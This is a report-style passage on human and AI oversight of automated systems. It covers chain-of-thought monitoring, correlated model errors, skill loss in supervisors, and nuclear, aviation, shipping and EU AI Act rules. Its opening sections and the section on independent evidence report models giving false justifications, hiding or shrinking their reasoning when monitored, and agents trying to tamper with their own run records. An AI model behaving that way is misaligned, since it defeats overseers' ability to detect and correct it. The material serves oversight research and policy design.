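Many models write out intermediate steps before they act. This text, called the chain of thought, seems to show why the model acted as it did, and companies use it as a safety measure. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one advanced AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and its reasoning text. But the supervised model writes the reasoning text, so that text is not an independent source.

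A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes tests from 2025 in which Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for them. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since argued that the hint test is too strict, because a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed on other measures.

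Those models are old, and AISI's newer results suggest that the problem is growing. AISI had models solve mathematics problems without writing any working. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. As models become able to solve more without writing their working, a reader can learn less from the working they do write.

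AISI also instructed models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models omit things in ordinary use, without such instructions. In separate tests, OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

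Reading an AI system's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. In a simulated security exercise that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra examined records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation does not explain the difference or give the number of records, so 51% should not be taken as a general rate. The monitor may have missed more violations because the reasoning gave innocent explanations for suspicious actions. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to a problem.

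In other experiments, the reasoning sometimes revealed problems that the actions alone did not. It would be sensible to judge the actions first, record the verdict, and only then read the reasoning. A reviewer could then add new suspicions based on the reasoning, but would need a good reason to drop an old one.

### Explanations for the supervisor

An agent can also explain its work when asked. This helps a supervisor catch errors only if a wrong answer comes with a worse explanation, or with one that makes the error easier to see.

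In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, people answered questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's explanations made them more likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites similar findings that chatbot users took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as signs of accuracy. Ghanem's paper on AI in software security mentions a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

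Explanations work better when they make an answer easy to check. In a 2023 study using mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made checking a route much easier than finding one. For the discount code, "I have made sure that each code works only once" gives the engineer nothing to check. A list of the situations the agent considered, each with the resulting price, is more useful because the engineer can see, without reading any code, that none of them involves a second order.

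### A second AI as checker

A second model can read every changed line at a speed that no person can match. But different models' errors overlap a good deal.

In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. If an organisation runs two models and asks a person to check only the cases where they disagree, nobody will check the cases where both make the same mistake.

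Studies of software have found similar results. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable to attack, and the models made broadly the same coding errors. In 2026, two research groups repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents in place of human programmers, and both found that the agents' programs often failed together. Ghanem notes that nobody has yet directly measured how errors coincide when related models build, defend and test the same software.

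An organisation can measure the overlap for its own pair of models. Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own errors by its miss rate on faults planted by someone else. If the checker misses 30% of the builder's errors and 10% of the planted faults, the ratio is 3. An organisation that tested the checker only with planted faults would expect it to miss 10 of every 100 builder errors, but it would miss 30.

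Using a model from another company reduces the overlap somewhat, but it is not always possible. For a time, OpenAI asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning of OpenAI's models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

In Gan and Gan's model, a better checker leaves people with less skill in reserve. With a mediocre checker, an organisation detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With an excellent one, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. These are model outputs, not measurements. People can also keep building and releasing software while a checker is unavailable, so its failure may not interrupt work or be noticed.

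### How supervising agents affects the supervisor

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision needs. A person using an agent pursues their own goal while also overseeing the agent. The agent produces plans, actions and requests for permission faster than anyone can properly review them. After many requests, people start approving without paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. They also lose practice, like the operators Bainbridge described.

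The paper describes a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate their models, whereas the tank's controller doesn't change according to how its operator reacts. If tired supervisors approve whatever reports are confident and easy to skim, training will favour such reports, and they will become even harder to question.

Evidence supports several steps in this argument, but the complete loop remains a hypothesis, and much of the evidence on agents consists of developers' accounts of their own experience. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper argues that agents are different because a search engine returns documents for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as they happen. This difference is real, but it doesn't show how much ability people will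 lose. Among other things, the paper recommends grouping related actions so that people can judge them together, and assigning the review to people who don't benefit from approval. It also acknowledges that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment on whether people learn the skills they would need to check an AI's code. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, one of which was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half of them had an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

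The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which matter most for checking an agent's code. Participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think helped them learn. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance, although four of the 26 people without AI did not finish the second task.

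AI users got very different results depending on how they used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
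| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn. The experiment also covers only about an hour of learning. It shows that people can complete a task with AI without acquiring the skill to check it, but it does not measure how fast experienced programmers lose their skills. The assistant was a 2024 model that answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, because people no longer have to think about how to phrase each question.

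### Remote staff of driverless vehicles

Companies that run driverless taxis employ remote staff to help when a vehicle encounters something unusual. In the arrangement that Waymo, a US operator, described in 2024, the vehicle sends a question, such as whether a lane is closed. A staff member looks at the vehicle's camera images and the software's own model of the surroundings, then answers or suggests a path. The driving software treats the response as one more piece of information and stays in control.

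The camera images are raw data and can expose a mistake in the software's interpretation. But they come from the vehicle, so a dirty lens or a blind spot affects both the software and the remote workers. The workers also rely on the vehicle to request help, and it sends no request if the software is wrong but registers no uncertainty.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how badly such an interpretation can fail. Another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. A bystander could have seen the mistake at once. Passengers, police officers and other drivers are independent sources, so an operating company needs a telephone line they can call, answered by staff with the authority to stop the vehicle.

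Requests for help can also arrive all at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo reported that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge of requests for confirmation delayed replies and added to the congestion. In a hypothetical fleet of 300 vehicles, each asks for help once every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds. Three staff would be busy less than half the time. But if half the vehicles ask within the same five minutes, the last one waits about 20 minutes. A company that sets its staffing by the average workload will have too few people when one problem affects the whole fleet.

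Remote staff get plenty of practice at answering routine questions, but this prepares them poorly for an emergency. Confirming that a lane is closed, for example, gives them no practice at working out what happened in a crash.

### Evidence that stays independent, and its cost

An agent's misunderstanding is least likely to distort evidence from outcomes measured outside the agent. The shop's payment records show repeated use of a discount code regardless of what the agent thought "twice" meant. But they show it only after the harm has happened. If the shop takes 10,000 orders a day and the fault wrongly discounts one in 200, the shop loses money on 50 orders a day. Releasing the change to 1% of customers first reduces this to one order every two days, but it also delays the discovery, and somebody still has to compare the records with what the shop intended.

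Records that the agent cannot edit show which commands it ran and which files it changed, but even a complete record doesn't show whether a command was a good idea. The restriction on editing matters because, according to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to tamper with their own run records. The records are cheap to store, but someone has to set up the permissions and find time to read what is recorded.

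Tests written by other people can expose a misreading if the testers work from the original request and not from the agent's code. A colleague who tries to use the discount code on two different days will find the fault. If the colleague interprets "twice" as the agent did, the test will miss the fault too, so whoever made the request should approve the list of test cases. If writing tests takes half an hour per change, an agent that makes 20 changes a day would require ten hours of test-writing, more than one person's working day. Most organisations will therefore have to reserve these tests for changes that could do serious damage.

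Unaided people who review a sample of an agent's work can find faults that both the agent and its automated checker miss, but this is a poor way to catch rare faults. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a month, 1% of them contain a serious fault, and reviewers find half of the faults in the changes they review. Reviewing 50 changes a month at 45 minutes each would take about a working week and find an average of one serious fault every four months. These reviews are mainly useful for revealing a large rise in the error rate and keeping the reviewers in practice.

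Ensuring that reviewers work unaided also takes effort. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. The researchers had to move to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens.

### When AI help improves checking

AI can find faults that people would miss. Ghanem describes the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems searched software for security flaws without human help. They found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and 18 real ones that nobody had known about. A program can prove that it has found a flaw by supplying an input that triggers it, and anyone can run that input without having to trust the program. A report that there are no flaws comes with no input to run, so someone who relied on these systems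 alone would not have known about the nine planted flaws they missed. A supervisor can therefore safely use a second AI's findings as a list of things to verify, but should be much more careful about assuming that a system is sound because the second AI reported no problems.

It is less clear whether adding a person improves on the AI alone. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticise companies for using the phrase "human in the loop" as reassurance without showing what the human contributes. They cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination was less accurate on decisions but did better on tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two also tended to help where the AI was no better than the person and to hurt where the AI was better. A supervisor may therefore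 lower average accuracy as models improve, but average accuracy is the wrong measure for someone whose job is to deal with rare, serious failures.

AI can also help people learn to check. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares Shen and Tamkin's result with a study by Contractor and Reyes, in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised their unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained were mainly those who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In other trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. People again chose how to use the AI, so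 an experiment should assign the way they use it at random. Until then, an organisation could reasonably let its reviewers ask an AI how a library works, and have them decide whether a change is correct before they see the AI's verdict.

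## What regulators require

Independent gauges and practice both cost money, and a company that skips them may see no consequences for years because good systems seldom fail. Regulators can require both, but some require independent information, others require practice, and much of what they publish is only advice.

A company or operator that breaks a binding rule can lose its licence. Guidance usually describes one acceptable way to satisfy a binding rule, and a company may propose another. A company is free to ignore a safety recommendation, though it may have to explain why after an accident.

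### Independent displays in nuclear control rooms

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has an unusually explicit policy on independent information. A reactor's protection system has several redundant channels, so that one broken channel cannot prevent a shutdown. In a digital system, these channels often run identical copies of the same software, so they share any design error, and a single unusual condition in the plant can trigger it in all of them at once. The failure can disable a safety function or make equipment act when it should not. According to the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), nobody can fully test a digital protection system unless it is fairly simple.

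Revision 9 of Branch Technical Position 7-19 (2024) guides NRC staff when they review a proposed digital system. It puts into practice a four-point policy from 1993 that the Commission revised in 2023. The first three points require an applicant to find out where a common-cause failure could occur, analyse its effects, and show that it is reasonably prevented, mitigated or unimportant to risk.

Point 4 requires the main control room to have displays and manual controls that are "independent and diverse from the proposed digital I&C [instrumentation and control] system". Operators use them to start the most important safety functions by hand and to monitor the related measurements. The NRC's examples of these functions for today's light-water reactors are controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant in the reactor, and closing off the containment building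 and keeping it intact.

The guidance treats independent information and a capable operator as parts of one safeguard. Besides confirming that the displays exist, a reviewer checks how manual switches are connected. A switch won't work if its signal passes through the computer that has failed, so it should connect to the safety equipment downstream of anything the failure could affect. The applicant also has to show that operators have procedures and training for the manual actions and can carry them out reliably in the time available.

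The displays do not have to be wired directly to the sensors, although Bainbridge suggested this for the main process information. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023), the memo that issued the revised policy to NRC staff, confirms that plants have had this freedom since 1993. A plant can therefore use a second computer if it is unlikely to share the first one's flaw. That is harder to show for two computers than for a computer and a needle gauge, because programs by separate programmers often failed on the same cases in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

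The policy covers failures caused by hidden defects in digital equipment and software. It would not have helped at Three Mile Island, where a second display of the pressurizer level would have misled the operators as the first did, even if its electronics were fully independent.

Branch Technical Position 7-19 is guidance, and compliance is not required, according to its cover page. An applicant that departs from it must identify the differences and explain how its own approach satisfies the regulations. But Point 4 is based on binding rules. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, the staff paper that proposed the revision, Dorman (2022) says that Point 4 clarifies existing requirements for manual controls and information displays, which NRC regulations take from engineering standards. The policy applies when a company seeks a new licence, a design approval or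 a licence amendment. A plant that keeps its old analogue controls does not have to add anything.

### What the 2023 change relaxed

Under the 1993 policy, an applicant that found a common-cause failure able to disable a safety function had to provide a diverse means of performing either that function or an adequate substitute. This could mean building a second automatic system. Since 2023, the applicant has been able to show instead that other design measures deal with the failure adequately, or that the failure adds too little risk to matter.

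To measure the added risk, an applicant would normally multiply the chance of the failure by its consequences. Nobody can confidently estimate that chance for digital systems, as Dorman acknowledges. The applicant may therefore assume the failure has happened and calculate how much more often the reactor core would be damaged. The NRC counts the failure as not risk significant if that increase is less than one in a million per year and the increase in large early releases of radioactivity is less than one in ten million.

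In an invented example, a plant's estimated rate of core damage is 20 events per million years of operation, or 20.6 if the digital system is assumed to have failed. The increase is 0.6, so the plant needs no diverse backup for that failure. If the rate with the failure were 25, the applicant would have to show that its design measures are adequate or install a backup.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected that assuming the failure is certain could distort the results, especially when combined with cautious assumptions about fires. The NRC staff disagreed in its *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*. An applicant may use a lower probability if it can defend the number as conservative. Assuming certain failure overstates the risk from a good system, but a less cautious method would rely on a reliability figure that nobody knows how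 to calculate.

The institute also wanted risk calculations to decide whether a plant needs the independent displays and controls of Point 4. The staff refused, because operators without them could not run the critical safety functions by hand after a digital failure, so Dorman's draft contained no exception. Under the Commission's final text, however, an applicant may "propose a different approach" if the plant's design has "a commensurate level of safety", and may use risk information to decide which safety functions count as critical.

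Even so, the revision relaxed the requirement for automatic backups much more than the requirement for displays. It may also make plants more dependent on their operators, because the policy lets an applicant count manual action, using the Point 4 controls, as the diverse means of dealing with a failure. A plant that chooses this over a second automatic system needs operators who can still take that action.

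### Keeping reactor operators in practice

US rules on practice for reactor operators are binding and unusually specific. Section 55.53 of the federal nuclear regulations (*Subpart F—Licenses*, in the online eCFR) requires operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter to keep their licences active. That is 56 or 60 hours, roughly one-ninth of a full-time job. The rule exists because some licence holders mostly do other work, such as training or management.

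Before an operator who falls short can return to the controls, the plant must certify that the operator's qualifications are current, and the operator must complete at least 40 hours of shift work under the direction of an active colleague. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all required shift handovers. This is a sensible way for the operator to catch up on the plant's current state.

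The shift rule does little to maintain manual control skill, however, because an operator at a plant that runs steadily at full power can spend all 56 hours watching the automatic controls.

Section 55.59 addresses that gap by requiring every operator to complete a continuing requalification programme, with a written examination and an annual operating test. The standard programme lists 27 manoeuvres and faults for operators to practise, where they apply to the plant. Operators practise 12 of these every year, including start-ups, shutdowns, manual control of the feedwater, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. They practise the other 15 every two years. This second group includes the two exercises closest to the concerns of this report, a failed nuclear instrument and a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the chain reaction.

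Two years is a long gap for a skill that operators seldom use. The programme is also less strict than the list suggests, because operators can do the exercises on a simulator and a senior operator gets credit for directing someone else who does them. With NRC approval, a plant can replace the list with a programme based on its own systematic analysis of the job. If the analysis is good, this could be better than the list, since operators can practise their weakest tasks more often.

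The nuclear rules require an annual operating test, which makes them stronger than a rule that only counts hours. Operators must show that they understand and can perform a broad sample of the actions their job may require. The plant usually gives the test, but the NRC can demand copies of it or set its own. If an operator fails, the NRC can require more training before the operator returns to duty. These sections were in force in August 2026 and had last changed in December 2024.

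### Reactors that ask less of their operators

Newer US rules replace fixed numbers with goals. In March 2026 the NRC unveiled Part 53, a separate set of licensing rules for advanced reactors (Marshall and Camacho, 2026, *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors*). Its "self-reliant-mitigation" category roughly covers plants designed to limit the harm from an accident without help from their operators.

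Operators of these plants must still train at the controls of the plant or a simulator and pass requalification examinations. An operator who fails must stop work until they have retrained and passed. But the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* sets no minimum number of shifts. The company must design a programme that keeps operators proficient in their duties and familiar with the state of the plant, and that includes steps for restoring proficiency after a lapse. The company also proposes how often to examine operators, and the NRC must approve the training and examination programmes before the company uses them.

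A further proposal, the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, covers microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. It would permit remote or autonomous operation and adjust staffing and qualifications to suit "potential reduced operator roles". The draft listed in the Federal Register (2026) still has a section on training, examination and proficiency programmes. According to Power Magazine, a single licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet of reactors.

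Lighter rules make sense if these reactors can stop safely without anyone's help, because Bainbridge's argument would not apply to them. Supervising a fleet might even keep operators in better practice. If each reactor needs attention once a year, someone who oversees 20 handles 20 real events a year instead of one. But identical reactors share design errors, so all 20 might need attention at the same time, as Waymo's vehicles did during the San Francisco power cut.

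### Standby instruments on airliners

Every jet airliner in US service must carry a third attitude indicator, in addition to one for each pilot. The instrument shows the angle of the nose and wings relative to the horizon, and without it a pilot in cloud can roll the aircraft over and not feel it. The eCFR's *Flight and navigational equipment* requires the third indicator to be visible to both pilots, work independently of the other two, and draw power from a source independent of the aircraft's generators. If the generators fail, it must keep working for at least 30 minutes without anyone having to switch it on.

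A standby instrument that comes on by itself in front of both pilots is harder to overlook than the GPS warning in the *Royal Majesty*'s chart room. It is also less likely to be out of action without anyone knowing, which is what happened with the switch at Buncefield.

The same section requires less for airspeed. Aircraft must have a heated pitot tube or equivalent protection against ice, but they don't need a source of airspeed that works without pitot tubes. Heated tubes iced up on Air France 447. If the tubes fail, pilots have a procedure based on nose angle and engine power, which depends on the attitude indicator being right.

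### Three landings in ninety days

The binding rule on practice requires much less. Under section 121.439 (eCFR, *Pilot qualification*), an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, all of which may be in an approved simulator. The rule sets no minimum for how much of each flight the pilot must fly by hand.

The US minimum of three landings in 90 days is low. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck's study made about ten in that time, and a quarter of them still exceeded licence limits when flying by hand.

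US rules for smaller commercial operators, in the eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, count only take-offs and landings that the captain made as "sole manipulator of the flight controls". The airline rule has no such wording.

Airline pilots who let their three required landings lapse get harder practice than those who stay current. To return, they must make three take-offs and landings supervised by a check pilot, including one take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and one landing from an instrument approach to the lowest permitted limits. Pilots who stay current face simulated engine failures only in their separate training and proficiency checks. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes requalifying as a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights, and many domestic pilots had to do it in simulators during the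 pandemic.

As of July 2026, the 90-day rule had not changed since June 2024, so regulators had not added a minimum amount of manual flying to it in that time.

### Manual flying as a recommendation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has asked for more manual flying for over a decade without requiring it. Its 2013 safety alert to airlines, *Manual Flight Operations*, encourages them to promote manual flying "when appropriate". According to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*, the FAA had found an increase in handling errors and warned that constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. Such alerts contain recommendations, and airlines may choose some other action. The European regulator, EASA, followed in April 2013 with a bulletin on the same subject, with "Recommendations are not mandatory" printed at the top.

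In May 2017 the FAA issued a second alert, which was again only advisory. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) reports that the alert urged airlines to write policies that encourage manual flying and to let crews judge when conditions are suitable. As in 2013, the FAA asked airlines to teach the alert's content in ground school and reinforce it in flight training and proficiency checks. Pilots who expect to be checked on a skill have a reason to practise it.

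Between the two alerts, government auditors examined whether the first had worked. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, criticised the FAA for not evaluating whether pilots' manual flying time had increased, according to a passage quoted in AVweb's *FAA Rapped On Pilot Skills*. The FAA also had no process for assessing whether pilots monitored the automation adequately or kept up their manual skills, as AIN (2016) reported. The auditors recommended that the FAA define measures of monitoring that airlines could use in training and evaluation.

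The auditors interviewed managers at only nine of 81 airlines, according to Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016). That is a small sample for judging airlines' training, but its size matters less for the main finding, which concerned the FAA's own processes.

The DOT Office of Inspector General cites an overall FAA estimate that automation is in use for 90% of flight time. At that rate, a pilot who flew 800 hours a year would fly 80 of them by hand, but long-haul pilots fly a smaller share by hand because they spend far more of their time in cruise on autopilot. To find the pilots who are out of practice, a regulator needs figures for each fleet, at least. Airlines could supply them, since flight data recorders register when the autopilot is on.

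### Ships

SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, binds ships through the laws of the countries whose flags they fly. It requires a magnetic compass or another means of finding the ship's heading that is "independent of any power supply". Ships that navigate by electronic charts must have a backup for them.

The rules are weaker on position. A ship must carry a receiver for a satellite or land-based radio navigation system, and one GPS receiver is enough. The backup for the electronic chart can be a second electronic chart, and if both take their position from GPS, spoofing makes both show the ship in the same wrong place. Larger ships must also carry radar, which can give an independent position near a coast, and watchkeeping rules require officers to check the position often enough with whatever aids they have. So the treaty generally gives officers the means to cross-check near land, which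 the officers of the *Royal Majesty* also had, but leaves the comparison to them.

SOLAS has one good rule on practice, which requires crews to hold an emergency steering drill at least every three months, including steering from the compartment that houses the steering machinery. Crews must also test manual steering after long use of the autopilot and before entering difficult waters, although this tests the equipment more than the person. Officers renew their certificates every five years, usually by showing that they served at least twelve months of that period at sea, and they can spend all of that time following a GPS track.

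Rules for ships with few or no people aboard are still developing. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been drafting a code for autonomous ships. Under its 2025 timetable, the IMO would adopt a voluntary version in May 2026, followed by a period of gathering experience. A mandatory code would follow by July 2030 and take effect on 1 January 2032. Until then, what remote control centre staff must know and how they stay in practice depend largely on the country that registers the ship.

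### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, concerns the people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and running critical infrastructure. The agent that edited the online shop's discount code would not normally count as high-risk, so the article doesn't cover most supervision of coding agents.

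Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness is a weak remedy, though, given that the students in the Berlin experiments had all heard that their aid could be wrong.

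Article 14 does not require independent information. An overseer may have to interpret the system's output using the maker's tools or the system's own explanations. A bank employee who sees an applicant's credit score and a list of reasons for it could be such an overseer without seeing the original documents.

The article comes closest to requiring independent information for AI that identifies people at a distance, for instance from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. A second check helps, but both people will probably compare the same two photographs, so they are likely to make the same mistake if the faces are very alike.

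Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not specify what competence is necessary, how an organisation should establish it, or what happens when it fades. It requires no minimum amount of practice, no procedure for people returning after a gap, and no test of unaided performance.

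A strict reading could fill part of that gap. Overseers must *have* the necessary competence, so an organisation whose staff have lost it is arguably in breach. But a regulator would struggle to prove this without a measure of competence. Leaving the wording open is also defensible, because the Act covers uses from exam marking to power grids and no single number of hours would suit them all. Technical standards and sector rules could supply the numbers, much as NRC guidance supplies detail that the underlying regulations lack.

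In the Act's original text, both articles apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The delay would give organisations more time to prepare, but would not add to the skill the articles require of overseers.

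### The sectors compared

| Sector | Independent information | Practice | Test of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | Displays and controls independent of new digital systems (guidance, with binding rules behind it) | Minimum shifts each quarter, supervised return after a lapse (binding) | Annual operating test and a written examination (binding) |
| US airliners | Third attitude indicator (binding) | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days (binding), more manual flying (recommended) | Proficiency checks (binding) |
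| Ships | Compass and chart backup, but no second kind of position source (binding) | Steering drills every three months (binding) | Mostly at first certification, since time at sea is usually enough for renewal |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Ability to interpret and overrule the system (binding) | None specified | None specified |

Only the nuclear rules deal with all three in detail. Aviation rules cover instruments closely and require pilots to be tested, but leave everyday manual flying up to the airlines. Shipping rules cover equipment more than the people who use it, apart from the steering drill. The AI Act gives overseers the power to intervene, on the assumption that they will know when to use it.

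The nuclear rule for returning after a lapse would be the easiest for regulators of AI to borrow, because they would not need to settle how many hours keep a reviewer competent. A hospital or software company could require anyone who has not judged a case without AI in the past three months to do a day of unaided work beside a colleague who has. The organisation would also find out fairly soon whether it still had such a colleague.

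## Testing whether operators could still judge and take over

The EU AI Act requires competent overseers but specifies no test of their competence. Many organisations plan for a human to step in if the system fails but do not state who, how fast or how reliably, so only a real failure could show that the plan is wrong.

### A claim that can fail

Engineers usually set out safety claims in a safety case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses the common definition: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. An argument that relies on an operator needs as much detail as one that relies on a physical component, such as a valve.

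Suppose the water tank has no automatic cut-off, and its level sensor sticks at the setpoint just as demand falls from 60 litres a minute to 40. The valve stays where it is, so the tank gains 20 litres a minute. With room for 1,200 litres above the setpoint, it overflows after an hour. The owner might make three claims, each of which could prove false: whoever is on shift will detect at least 90% of stuck sensors, raise false alarms on no more than 5% of sound readings, and have the tank under manual control within 45 minutes. These figures are invented.

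| Part of the claim | For the tank | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The fault | The level sensor sticks at a believable value | Maintenance records in which most failures are of another kind |
| The evidence left | The glass tube and the flow meters | A clogged tube, or flow meters that fail along with the sensor |
| The time available | 60 minutes until the tank overflows | An operator who needs longer |
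| The detection rate | 90%, with false alarms on at most 5% of sound readings | A lower score on a test |
| The people | One operator, alone on the night shift | A test that operators pass only with a supervisor's help |

The claim has to hold for each operator, because a high average can hide a weak operator. If four operators detect 98% of faults and a fifth detects 58%, the average is 90%, but the tank is poorly protected whenever the fifth is on duty.

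Operators must also intervene successfully after they detect a fault. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. If the tank's operators detect 90% of stuck sensors and succeed in 95% of the takeovers that follow, they prevent 85.5% of overflows. With one such fault every two years, the tank would still overflow about once every 14 years. The owner can decide whether that is acceptable.

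### Measuring detection with seeded faults

Real faults are usually too rare to use for testing people. Gan and Gan therefore propose using seeded faults, known errors that a tester plants to see whether people find them. Software engineers have long checked their tests the same way, by planting bugs and counting how many the tests catch.

For the tank, the tester prepares 200 sets of readings new to the operator. Each set shows the level on the screen, the level in the glass tube, and the flows in and out over an hour. In 100 of them, the level sensor has stuck. These faults are hardest to detect when the real level has moved only a few centimetres, because the tube and flow meters are not much more precise than that. The tester switches off the system's fault display, and the operator marks each set as faulty or sound. The sound sets are essential because an operator who marked every set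 as faulty would find all 100 faults.

The tester then calculates sensitivity, the d′ introduced earlier, from the share of faulty cases the operator caught (the hit rate) and the share of sound cases the operator wrongly marked as faulty:

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here z(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution falls. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.645. Detecting 90% of faults with 5% false alarms therefore requires a d′ of 1.28 + 1.645, or 2.93.

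Suppose an operator catches 80 of the 100 faults and raises five false alarms. The score is 0.84 + 1.645, or 2.49, which is below the requirement. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′ (the typical size of the chance variation) is about 0.25, so this operator might well score 2.7 on another test, and the shortfall of 0.44 doesn't quite rule out a true d′ of 2.93. To show with 95% confidence that they meet the requirement, an operator would need about 96 hits and only four false alarms. The organisation has to decide in advance whether an uncertain result counts as a pass or a fail.

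A longer test reduces the uncertainty. At a low false-alarm rate, most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases, because they produce only a handful of false alarms. Gan and Gan calculate that with 400 sound cases the standard error falls to 0.16. But at two minutes a case, the test then takes nearly 17 hours instead of under seven. Pooling several operators' results requires less testing of each one, but it may hide a weak operator.

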